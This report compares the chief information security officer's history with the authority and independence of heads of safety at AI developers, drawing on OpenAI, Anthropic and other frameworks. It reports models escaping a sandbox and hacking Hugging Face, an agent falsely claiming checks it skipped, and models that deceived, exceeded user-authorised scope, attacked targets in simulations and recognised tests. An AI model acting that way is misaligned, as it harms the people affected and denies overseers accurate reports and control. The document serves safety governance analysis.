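# What the history of the chief information security officer teaches heads of safety at AI developers

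## What a CISO does and who heads safety at an AI developer

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. The CISO's staff look for weaknesses, decide which to fix first, control access to machines and files, watch for intruders and respond when one gets in. They also keep the organisation compliant with security law and with standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management. Some CISOs report to the chief executive. Others report to the chief information officer (CIO), who buys and runs the systems that the CISO checks for weaknesses.

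Executives have standing reasons to discount security risks, because shipping a product a month early brings in visible revenue, while a prevented theft doesn't show up in the accounts. Companies created the CISO to answer for those risks anyway. More recently, developers of advanced AI have made people similarly answerable for the harm a model might do. These people include heads of preparedness, alignment, safety systems, and trust and safety, and this report calls them all heads of safety.

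What heads of safety can learn from the CISO's history depends on which features of the CISO's position made the role effective or ineffective, and whether heads of safety share them. The comparison is an analogy, and a fairly loose one in places, because the two jobs deal with different dangers and the AI posts are still changing.

### How the CISO's job grew

Citicorp, the parent of Citibank, appointed the first CISO in 1995. Russian hackers had broken into the bank's systems and stolen more than $10 million (Coury, 2024, *Looking Forward, Looking Back*). The board then told the chief executive to find a security executive, according to SecurityWeek, and the bank hired Steve Katz, who had set up a security department at Morgan Guaranty in the 1980s. Katz recalled that a recruiter called him amid rumours of the hack and offered him a job with a title nobody had used before (interview quoted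 in ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away*, 2023). According to SC Magazine's *Listen*, he was told to build the best information security department in the world and to limit the damage from the hack. In his 1997 slides, *Data Classification, Controls & Encryption*, Katz expressed the office's concerns as plain questions, such as whether the bank knew who was using a service and could control what they did.

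The board ordered the hiring of Katz after an indisputable loss. Heads of AI safety have had to argue from forecasts instead, because their employers created the posts before any model had done harm on the scale the posts are meant to prevent.

The CISO's role spread as laws required companies to disclose security failures and required some organizations to put someone in charge of security. A California law in force from July 2003 required companies to tell residents when an intruder had acquired their unencrypted personal data, and by 2018 every American state had a similar law. Companies could now count what a breach cost them in customer letters, lawyers and press coverage. A 2002 federal statute required each US government agency to have a senior information security officer, health privacy rules required hospitals and insurers to name a security official, and in 2017 New York's financial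 regulator told the banks and insurers it oversaw to designate a CISO. The CISO still came later than the CIO, whose role boards had defined by the early 1980s, according to ISACA's *From Humble Beginnings*, a history from a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. A CISO therefore often joined a company where someone else already controlled the computers and their budget.

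Large breaches raised the role to board level. The American retailer Target had no CISO when thieves took about 40 million customers' card numbers in late 2013, and it hired its first the next year. New York's rule required the CISO to report to the board in writing at least once a year. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required American listed companies to describe how their boards oversee cyber risk. The rise was uneven, though. The US government created a federal CISO in 2016 but placed the post under the federal CIO. The online history *The Rise of the CISO* concludes that organisations still define the role inconsistently.

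CISOs later faced legal action personally. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, over the concealment of a breach. In 2023 the SEC sued Timothy Brown, the CISO of the software company SolarWinds, but later dropped the case.

### Four kinds of safety work

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described its safety work in enough detail to tell the AI roles apart.

Preparedness is the work of measuring whether a model could help cause severe harm and deciding what safeguards it would then need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three sets of capabilities that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. For each set, it defines thresholds by what a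 model can do. For instance, a model crosses the lower biological threshold if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond the help available from 2021 tools. To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, the team runs automated tests and, less often, slower studies with human experts, which also check the automated tests.

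The head of preparedness chooses the tests, draws up the threat models (accounts of who might do what harm, and how) and coordinates the safeguards. OpenAI's job advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, describes the holder as the "directly responsible leader" for all of this, with a small team. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year plus equity in December 2025, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the job would be stressful. The post sat inside the company's Safety Systems organisation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the chief executive or a delegate had the final say on a launch.

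The nearest equivalent to preparedness work in a CISO's office is risk assessment, together with penetration testing, in which experts try to break in with the company's permission. A penetration tester who reaches the payroll database has shown that an attacker could do so. Preparedness staff cannot let a novice build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they measure proxies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets AI laws in California and the European Union, states that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. A head of preparedness therefore has to make a case with less conclusive evidence than a CISO often has. The preparedness team also sets targets for other people's work. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, another job advertisement, lists keeping misuse safeguards, alignment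 tools and security measures on track among the team's duties. Similarly, CISOs commonly write standards that the IT department has to meet.

Alignment is the work of making models do what their developers and users intend. The head of alignment decides how to train models for this and what evidence would show that the training has worked. Much of that evidence is how models behave under pressure. Testers create situations and hostile requests to probe for deception or scheming, and staff check records of real use for signs of the same behaviour. OpenAI cites trying to escape a container and lying to appease the user as examples of failure. The CISO's counterpart is the insider-threat programme, which limits permissions and monitors for odd behaviour because someone with legitimate access may turn against the company. OpenAI also draws this parallel, perhaps unintentionally, in its governance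 framework, which lists the sandboxing of models (running them in a sealed-off environment) under insider threats, next to staff screening. The parallel is limited because alignment researchers are responsible for forming the model's character, whereas a CISO does not form an employee's.

Safety systems is the broadest title and the hardest to define. According to OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, the team's job is to ensure that the company's best models are safe to deploy. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that under Johannes Heidecke, who took over in 2024, the work included model alignment, reward systems that train a model against written rules, and the preparedness tests. The head decides which of these safeguards a product needs and whether the checks on that product are good enough to present to the people who approve launches.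 OpenAI has advertised for a programme manager to track the safety reviews and risk tables in its launch process, which suggests the kind of documents the head deals with. This post is the closest overall to the CISO's, because its holder is responsible for the finished product and depends on specialists for the parts.

A trust and safety team writes and enforces the rules against misuse of a product. Its head decides what users may not do, whom to ban and when to call the police. The team uses live traffic to measure how many harmful requests its detectors catch, how many harmless ones they flag, how long it takes to block a known jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals), and whether a banned user can come back under a new account. This is very similar to the work of a CISO's security operations centre, where analysts sort through alarms and lock accounts.

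The division of work between these jobs changes. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its preparedness work and left it to rules on model behaviour, bans on political campaigning and the investigators who look for influence operations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sorts safety work by stage: containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely once staff are using them, and guarding against misuse and misalignment once the public has them. A head of safety whose remit covers one stage would need help from all four specialisms.

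### The security chief, the compliance officer and the lawyers

An AI developer also has its own CISO, who protects the company's assets from outsiders and disloyal staff, while the head of safety is concerned with how the model affects everyone else. The most important assets are the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI protects its weights with encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access.

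The CISO and the head of safety still need each other. A model with dangerous capabilities is worth more to a thief, so OpenAI's preparedness rules call for stronger security controls as well as safeguards against misuse, and a head of preparedness cannot supply those controls alone. Both can also be responsible for responding to the same incident. In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and an escape like that is arguably both, since the CISO has to explain why the sandbox failed and the head of safety has to explain what the models did.

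The chief compliance officer checks that the company does what the law and its own policies require. The general counsel advises the company on the law and defends its position. Neither job includes judging whether a model is dangerous, but both officers can shape what a head of safety has to do, because they interpret the company's duties. At OpenAI, the legal department determines which changes the governance framework needs and oversees them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also has a general counsel separate from its safety posts, and Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* reports that the previous general counsel is moving to a role that coordinates with governments abroad.

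### Who holds the posts

Two OpenAI documents list these jobs together. On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors, including Altman, with five technical leaders as members. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the governance framework, which lists the officers who may propose changes to it.

| Post | May 2024: on the board's safety committee | May 2026: may propose changes to the framework |
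|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry, Head of Preparedness | Head of Preparedness |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng, Head of Safety Systems | Head of Safety Systems |
| Alignment | John Schulman, Head of Alignment Science | – |
| Security | Matt Knight, Head of Security | Chief Information Security Officer |
| Research | Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist | – |
| Compliance | – | Chief Compliance Officer |
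| Legal | – | General Counsel |

The lists serve different purposes, so a post's absence from one does not prove that OpenAI had abolished it. But they do show quite different roles for a head of safety. In 2024 the safety leaders sat with directors on a body that made recommendations to the full board. The 2026 framework lets two of them suggest amendments, along with the lawyers, the Safety Advisory Group (a panel of internal safety leaders) and executive leadership. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's act and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code, and no individual is responsible for either. Neither list includes a head of trust and safety, even though OpenAI expects to rely heavily on monitoring after release to counter harmful manipulation.

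The 2026 list went out of date within weeks. According to Stan, Heidecke's departure became public in July, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan also reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Glaese is also head of alignment, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists among the summer's other departures Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam, who had once led a team on "mission alignment".

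Then in August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since senior staff divide the work by subject in both. Constantin complained that no single team now had the whole picture. That may be right, but a CISO's specialists also work in separate groups, and it matters more whether one person collects their results and can act on them. At OpenAI that person now appears to be Jain. The spokesperson did not mention a head of preparedness, the post that OpenAI had advertised eight months earlier and had written into its governance framework in May.

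Google DeepMind (2025) describes its risk assessment, which begins with early-warning tests of a model and includes an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Security managers call this step risk acceptance and want a named person to sign for it.

Anthropic has gone further towards naming one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires, promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer from its first version in 2023 through version 2.2. Under the version of May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. The company has since rewritten the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has sections on risk reports and on their review by outsiders. According to AI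 Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and then the chief technology officer. Citicorp had to look outside the company for Katz, while Anthropic chose founders who already ran its science and technology. They had more weight in the company than a hired CISO usually has, but they also shared the ambitions that the officer was there to check.

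## Authority to delay or stop a launch

Kaplan and McCandlish had the standing of founders. Most heads of safety are employees, so what they can do about a launch they consider dangerous depends on the authority the company has given them.

The authority to delay or stop a launch comes in four grades. In the first, the head of safety can only give advice, and someone else decides. In the second, a launch needs the head of safety's approval, although a more senior executive can usually overrule a refusal. The third is a veto, which the chief executive can't simply override. The fourth is the power to reverse a decision already made, for example by withdrawing a model from sale or stopping a training run halfway. A person can hold some of these powers without the others. For example, a security analyst on the night shift can often cut off a server under attack but had no say in whether the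 company bought it.

A required sign-off can deter a launch even if someone can overrule it, because in a well-run company overruling it leaves a record. That record is a risk acceptance, in which a named person agrees to go ahead despite the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. An executive who would ignore an opinion may be less willing to sign a document that contradicts it.

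### Microsoft's Final Security Review

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread across the internet through flaws in Microsoft's web server software. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look at alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told staff in a memo that security had to come ahead of new features. The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while developers searched the code for flaws. In 2004 Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle process compulsory for products that faced the internet or handled sensitive data.

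The process ends with a Final Security Review. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who helped build the process, explained in 2005 that the review's sole purpose was to decide whether the software was secure enough to release to customers. Microsoft's central security team carried out the review two to six months before the developers expected to finish, so that there was still time to act on the findings.

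Much of the review's authority comes from a "bug bar" that the product team and a security adviser agree on at the start of the project. The bar might be that no known flaw rated critical or important may remain at release. Under Microsoft's 2010 guide to the process, teams must never relax the bar once they have set it. At the final review, the adviser compares the product with the bar and examines the team's threat models, code-scanning results and requests for exceptions.

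If the team has fixed or mitigated every problem, the product passes. It can also pass with exceptions if the adviser accepts that the team can't fix some problem in time, perhaps because it lies deep in an old design. The team then logs that problem for the next release. If the adviser and the team can't agree, the adviser can't approve the product and the team can't release it. The team then has to meet whatever requirements it can or escalate the decision to senior executives.

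The adviser therefore has a required sign-off but no veto. The sign-off is still fairly strong, because the two sides agree on the bar before anyone knows how late the project will run or what the review will find. If they disagree, the product stays unreleased, and the people who want to ship it must ask an executive to take responsibility for a specific flaw. If the security adviser could only warn, the adviser would have to appeal to the executive instead.

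Other organisations divide this authority differently. In the US government, a senior manager called the authorising official must sign to accept the remaining risk on an agency's behalf before its computer system goes into use. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology lets the official delegate almost all of the work but not the signature. New York's financial regulator gives CISOs a narrow power of approval. A bank needs its CISO's written approval to replace multi-factor authentication (asking for a second proof of identity besides a password) with an equivalent control. Few CISOs can veto a product outright, and Microsoft's security staff got their sign-off only after worms had embarrassed the company and its chairman had backed the staff.

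### Advice at OpenAI

The final review has a rough counterpart in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. Staff first check whether the framework covers the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, the panel of internal safety leaders, decides doubtful cases. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some agents for internal use, and some changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them. Staff then run automated capability tests and send the group a capabilities report. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for slower, deeper tests.

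The framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

For a model over a threshold, staff write a safeguards report. It lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each route, the evidence that they work and the residual risk. The group then recommends launching, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and suggests better ones or a more limited launch. Its chair can settle disagreements among members. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is an unusual instruction for a safety reviewer, although a security adviser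 who wanted to keep a product team's goodwill might well work the same way.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. Under the framework, this person can also decide without the group's participation, and the group can't "filibuster". The power to decide without the group matters more than the power to overrule its recommendation. Under Microsoft's review, an adviser holds up a product until they approve it, whereas OpenAI's group can only advise, because it can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion.

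OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations. A chief executive who launched against the group's advice would therefore risk employees finding out. The chief executive may also delegate the launch decision, which lets someone other than the head of the company accept the risk. The American government's guidance for its own systems forbids delegating risk acceptance below the authorising official. But delegation could also give a head of safety the final decision, for as long as the chief executive allowed it.

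The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision or require a different course. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, when OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The oversight committee had authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, as OpenAI restructured its business, Delaware's attorney general recorded that the committee had a broader power to halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds.

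The committee can therefore veto a release, while the full board has the power to reverse a decision. Directors hold both powers, so a head of safety benefits only if the committee hears about a disagreement in time. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require that disputes between the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive be sent to it. Under Microsoft's process, a dispute that the adviser and the product team can't settle has to go to executives before the product can ship.

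### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety officer takes part in decisions as well as giving advice. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on the models it has released and on the riskier ones it uses only internally. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weak points in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then review the draft and the criticism, and both approve the report. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans to develop or deploy models.

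For models released between reports, the officer has a separate duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, so a sales team can't easily promise a customer something the safety rules forbid.

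On paper this is a required sign-off, but it may amount to a veto, because the policy has no procedure for the chief executive to go ahead alone. The policy also has no procedure for settling a disagreement, so the effect of a refusal depends on who can replace the officer, and therefore on how independent the officer is from the executives whose work they judge.

A developer might argue that its dangerous model adds little to the existing danger because competitors already sell something similar. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the officer make the decision, and those two bodies only receive it afterward.

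This is a sensible place to ask for more approval, because a company under commercial pressure can always argue that "someone else will do it anyway". OpenAI would also let itself lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit what can be decided, but the chief executive would still make the decision. Anthropic's rule also has a weakness. Someone has to judge whether marginal risk has played a "major role", and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer can use that power to bring in the board and the Trust, or to keep the decision between the officer and the chief executive if the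 two agree.

Anthropic's earlier rules gave its safety staff a different sort of power. According to GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. When a written rule requires work to stop after a particular finding, whoever makes that finding has considerable authority, even without a formal say over launches. A bug bar works the same way. Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

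Anthropic's current policy requires a delay only in certain situations, all involving what the company defines as highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In another, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Outside those situations, a delay is optional. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but that decision belongs to the people who approve launches. A head of safety below them can no longer point to a general rule that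 obliges the company to stop.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers also leave the decision to senior executives or committees. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Once a model reaches one, general release has to wait until a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The February 2025 version named several councils that could approve a response, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. This arrangement gives safety staff something close to a sign-off if they dominate the council that decides, but leaves them as advisers if product executives dominate it.

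Microsoft did not keep its security adviser's sign-off in its published rules for advanced AI. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, staff send the capability assessments and a deployment recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or to their delegates. The recommendation must argue that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. The officers make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, gives the decision to a leadership team, which can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards.

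### One launch under each set of rules

Suppose a developer plans to release in three weeks an agent, a model that carries out tasks on customers' computers. In alignment tests, the model stays within the task the user set but fails the test of whether it reports truthfully on what it did. In 8 out of 100 trials, it claims to have run checks that it skipped, and staff had set the limit at 3. The head of safety wants two months to retrain the model. The head of product wants to launch on time and have a second model watch for false reports.

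If the company treated the failed test as Microsoft treats a security flaw above the bug bar, it would delay the launch by default. The head of product could offer the monitor as a mitigation, and the head of safety could accept it as an exception, with retraining logged for the next version. If the head of safety refused, the head of product would have to persuade a senior executive to accept the risk.

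At OpenAI, staff would first need to establish what else the model can do. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm from three sets of capabilities, so a failed honesty test wouldn't trigger its safeguard requirements if the model were below the High level in all three. The company would have to rely on other rules to address the failure. If the model were at the High level in cybersecurity, staff would need to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. The framework lists five claims they could use, and one or more can be enough: that the model can't act alone, that its values are sound, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other models oversee it effectively, or that it lacks the access to do damage.

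The failed test would badly weaken the claims about values and instructions. The head of product could drop both claims and rely on oversight. The Safety Advisory Group would then want evidence that the monitor works. For instance, testers could deliberately train an agent to misbehave and count how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor caught nearly every case, the group might recommend launching, and the framework would give the head of safety little basis for objecting, since false reports are unlikely to kill thousands of people if a monitor reliably catches them. If it missed many, the group would probably recommend a delay, but the chief executive could launch anyway unless the board or its committee stepped in.

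Anthropic's policy has no limit like 3 in 100. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would ask whether the benefits of launching justify the risk, and the officer could refuse to approve. The officer might find it hard to justify a refusal under a policy about catastrophic risk if the model only exaggerated its diligence. A refusal would be easier to justify if the company's own researchers relied on the model, because a model that misreports its work could then corrupt the evidence about whether its successors are safe, which the policy treats as a separate threat. If the case for launching came to depend on an argument from the head of product that competitors' agents mislead their users just as often, the board and the Trust would also have to approve the risk report.

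At Google DeepMind, the failed test would matter to the extent that it weakened a safety case the framework already required. At Microsoft, executive officers would see it as part of the evidence for a recommendation. Meta's framework, as first published, covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the leadership team might never have reviewed a dishonest agent.

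| Rules | Who decides on the launch | What the safety or security side has | Who can stop it over the decider's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Final Security Review | Security adviser, or senior executives after escalation | Required sign-off | Senior executives |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Chief executive or a delegate | Advice | Board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Required sign-off, possibly a veto | Board and Trust, if marginal risk is central to the case |
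| Google DeepMind (2025) | A corporate governance body | Depends on who sits on the body | Not specified |
| Microsoft's AI framework (2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | Advice | Not specified |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team | Advice | Not specified |

"Not specified" means not specified in the published frameworks. Any company's board can overrule its managers, but it is a weak check on a launch three weeks away if it has to discover a problem itself and has no set time to review it.

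The case also shows that a head of safety's authority depends on the scope of the rules. A head of safety can have a formal role in decisions about catastrophic risk but none in a decision about a model that lies to customers. Microsoft's security review had a broader scope, because a serious but ordinary flaw was enough to fail a product.

### Who stopped the launches of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models or training. A delay is good evidence of a head of safety's authority only if the chief executive wanted to go ahead, because if both want to delay, the delay will happen whatever the rules are.

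OpenAI first announced its slowdown on 7 August. It said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, and that it would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also suspended some research in which models could run code or reach the internet, and had resumed each piece of work only after checking it.

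Part of this followed from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which says that the company should halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified the safeguards that such a model needs. A finding by the staff who tested Astra could therefore have serious consequences, even though their formal role was to advise. But the rule left room for judgement. OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and it said it had slowed development of Astra and paused a significant number of workloads, while some training that met the new requirements continued.

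The two-week pause and the hold on the largest run seem to have been management's choice. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra as reasons, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, which it planned to revise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the plan as a rewrite. The company's account uses "we" throughout and names nobody as the decision-maker. The decision is hard to attribute to the head of preparedness, because by then the Financial Times had reported, and OpenAI had denied, that the preparedness team no longer existed. Altman, or someone acting for him, must at least have agreed. As at Citicorp in 1995, the argument for security came from an actual break-in, although this time the company's own models had carried it out.

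One new rule from that August did give staff the power to stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to convince an executive first. Security operations centres have worked in a similar way for years. A company can delegate this power more easily than the power to block a launch, because a pause of a few hours does little harm and the team can undo it. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

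The slowdown didn't last long for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The finding changed the conditions of the launch but didn't prevent it. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning, which may have been long enough to build adequate safeguards.

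The next model gives better evidence of a safety team's influence. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on one evaluation of whether it stayed within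 its authorised scope and another of whether it reported its actions.

Shelving the model was bad for OpenAI's business. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. A company that accepts that sort of loss on someone's advice usually takes that person seriously. The grounds for the decision also suggest this, because Jain cited alignment results, which by themselves don't oblige OpenAI to stop anything under the Preparedness Framework.

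But Altman had his own reasons to agree. OpenAI's agents had caused a series of incidents at other organisations, the company had been calling for AI development to slow down, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to safety worries. Jackson attributes the decision to the company without naming a person. If OpenAI followed its framework, Altman or his delegate made the decision, and Jain supplied the evidence and a recommendation that one of them accepted. A head of safety may announce a decision because they made it or because they are the most credible person to explain it.

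It would help to know when OpenAI set the bar that the model missed. If the company had fixed the acceptable level of deception before testing began, Jain's team was applying something like a bug bar, and Altman would have had to make an exception to launch. If executives saw the results first and then judged them too poor, the bar only described their decision. Comparison with a predecessor is also an awkward standard. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A head of safety with the power to reverse a launch would at least have had to consider withdrawing Astra.

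Jackson argues that no private company should make these decisions, because its competitors gain from any delay and it has a strong incentive to go ahead with the launch next time. That argument supports giving a regulator the veto, even if OpenAI's head of safety were very powerful. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also less final than it sounded, since OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

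Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest of these cases because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

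So the chief executive chose to wait. The Responsible Scaling Officer may have pressed for the delay or may only have agreed to it. The officer's power to withhold approval matters when the chief executive wants to proceed, so this delay doesn't test it. Starting the training run in January would be a better test, if Anthropic treats that as one of the development decisions the officer must approve.

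## Independence from the executives whose work is being judged

Suppose Anthropic's policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve the training run planned for January, and the officer refuses. If the chief executive can appoint a more agreeable officer the next morning, the refusal will delay the run by only a day. An officer with authority over a launch is independent only if the executives who wanted the launch cannot punish or replace the officer for using that authority.

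Five questions give a fair measure of independence. Who appoints the person? Who sets their pay, including bonuses and shares? Who assesses their work? Who can remove them? And can they speak to the board alone, with no executive in the room or editing their papers? An executive who controls even one of these matters has some leverage. If the board appoints a head of safety but a research director's appraisal decides the bonus, the head of safety has a reason to avoid conflict with that director. Access to the board matters because without it, the board may hear only the chief executive's version of a dispute.

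A person can have independence without authority, or the reverse. An internal auditor can't stop a product, but in a well-run company the chief executive can't sack the auditor without the board's consent. Microsoft's security advisers could delay a product, but executives could presumably have reassigned an adviser who did so too often.

A CISO who reports to the CIO has to judge the work of their own manager. Suppose the CIO has promised a new payment system by June, and in May the CISO's testers find that an attacker could read the customer database. The CISO has to take that finding to the person who made the promise, controls the security budget and writes the CISO's appraisal. Even without suppressing anything, the CIO can discourage such reports by asking each time whether the finding is really critical. After a few years, the CISO will know which findings are worth raising. Because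 of this conflict, many companies have moved the post under the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the general counsel.

### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI's safety teams have been in a similar position since July 2026, when a merger with research put them under Mia Glaese. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Glaese reports to Mark Chen, whose research organisation builds the models that the safety teams test. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead, so it may have been a smaller change from past practice than it looked.

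PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke resigned as head of safety systems after the reorganisation, but the timing doesn't show that Heidecke objected to it.

In a memo to staff, Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also argued that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

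The argument for involving the safety team earlier is good. The agent in the previous section, for example, claimed to have run checks it had skipped. A safety team that first sees the model three weeks before launch can only ask for a delay or a patch. If the team had been present when researchers designed the training, it might have noticed that the model was rewarded for reporting a check whether or not it had run one. Correcting that early could take an afternoon, while retraining the finished model would take two months.

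Safety staff also need to know what researchers know. Tests go out of date as models improve, and a tester who can't get a model to perform at its best will underestimate what it can do. The researchers may know that a change in training has made the model better at recognising when it is being tested. An independent team without this knowledge can end up assessing whatever the researchers give it.

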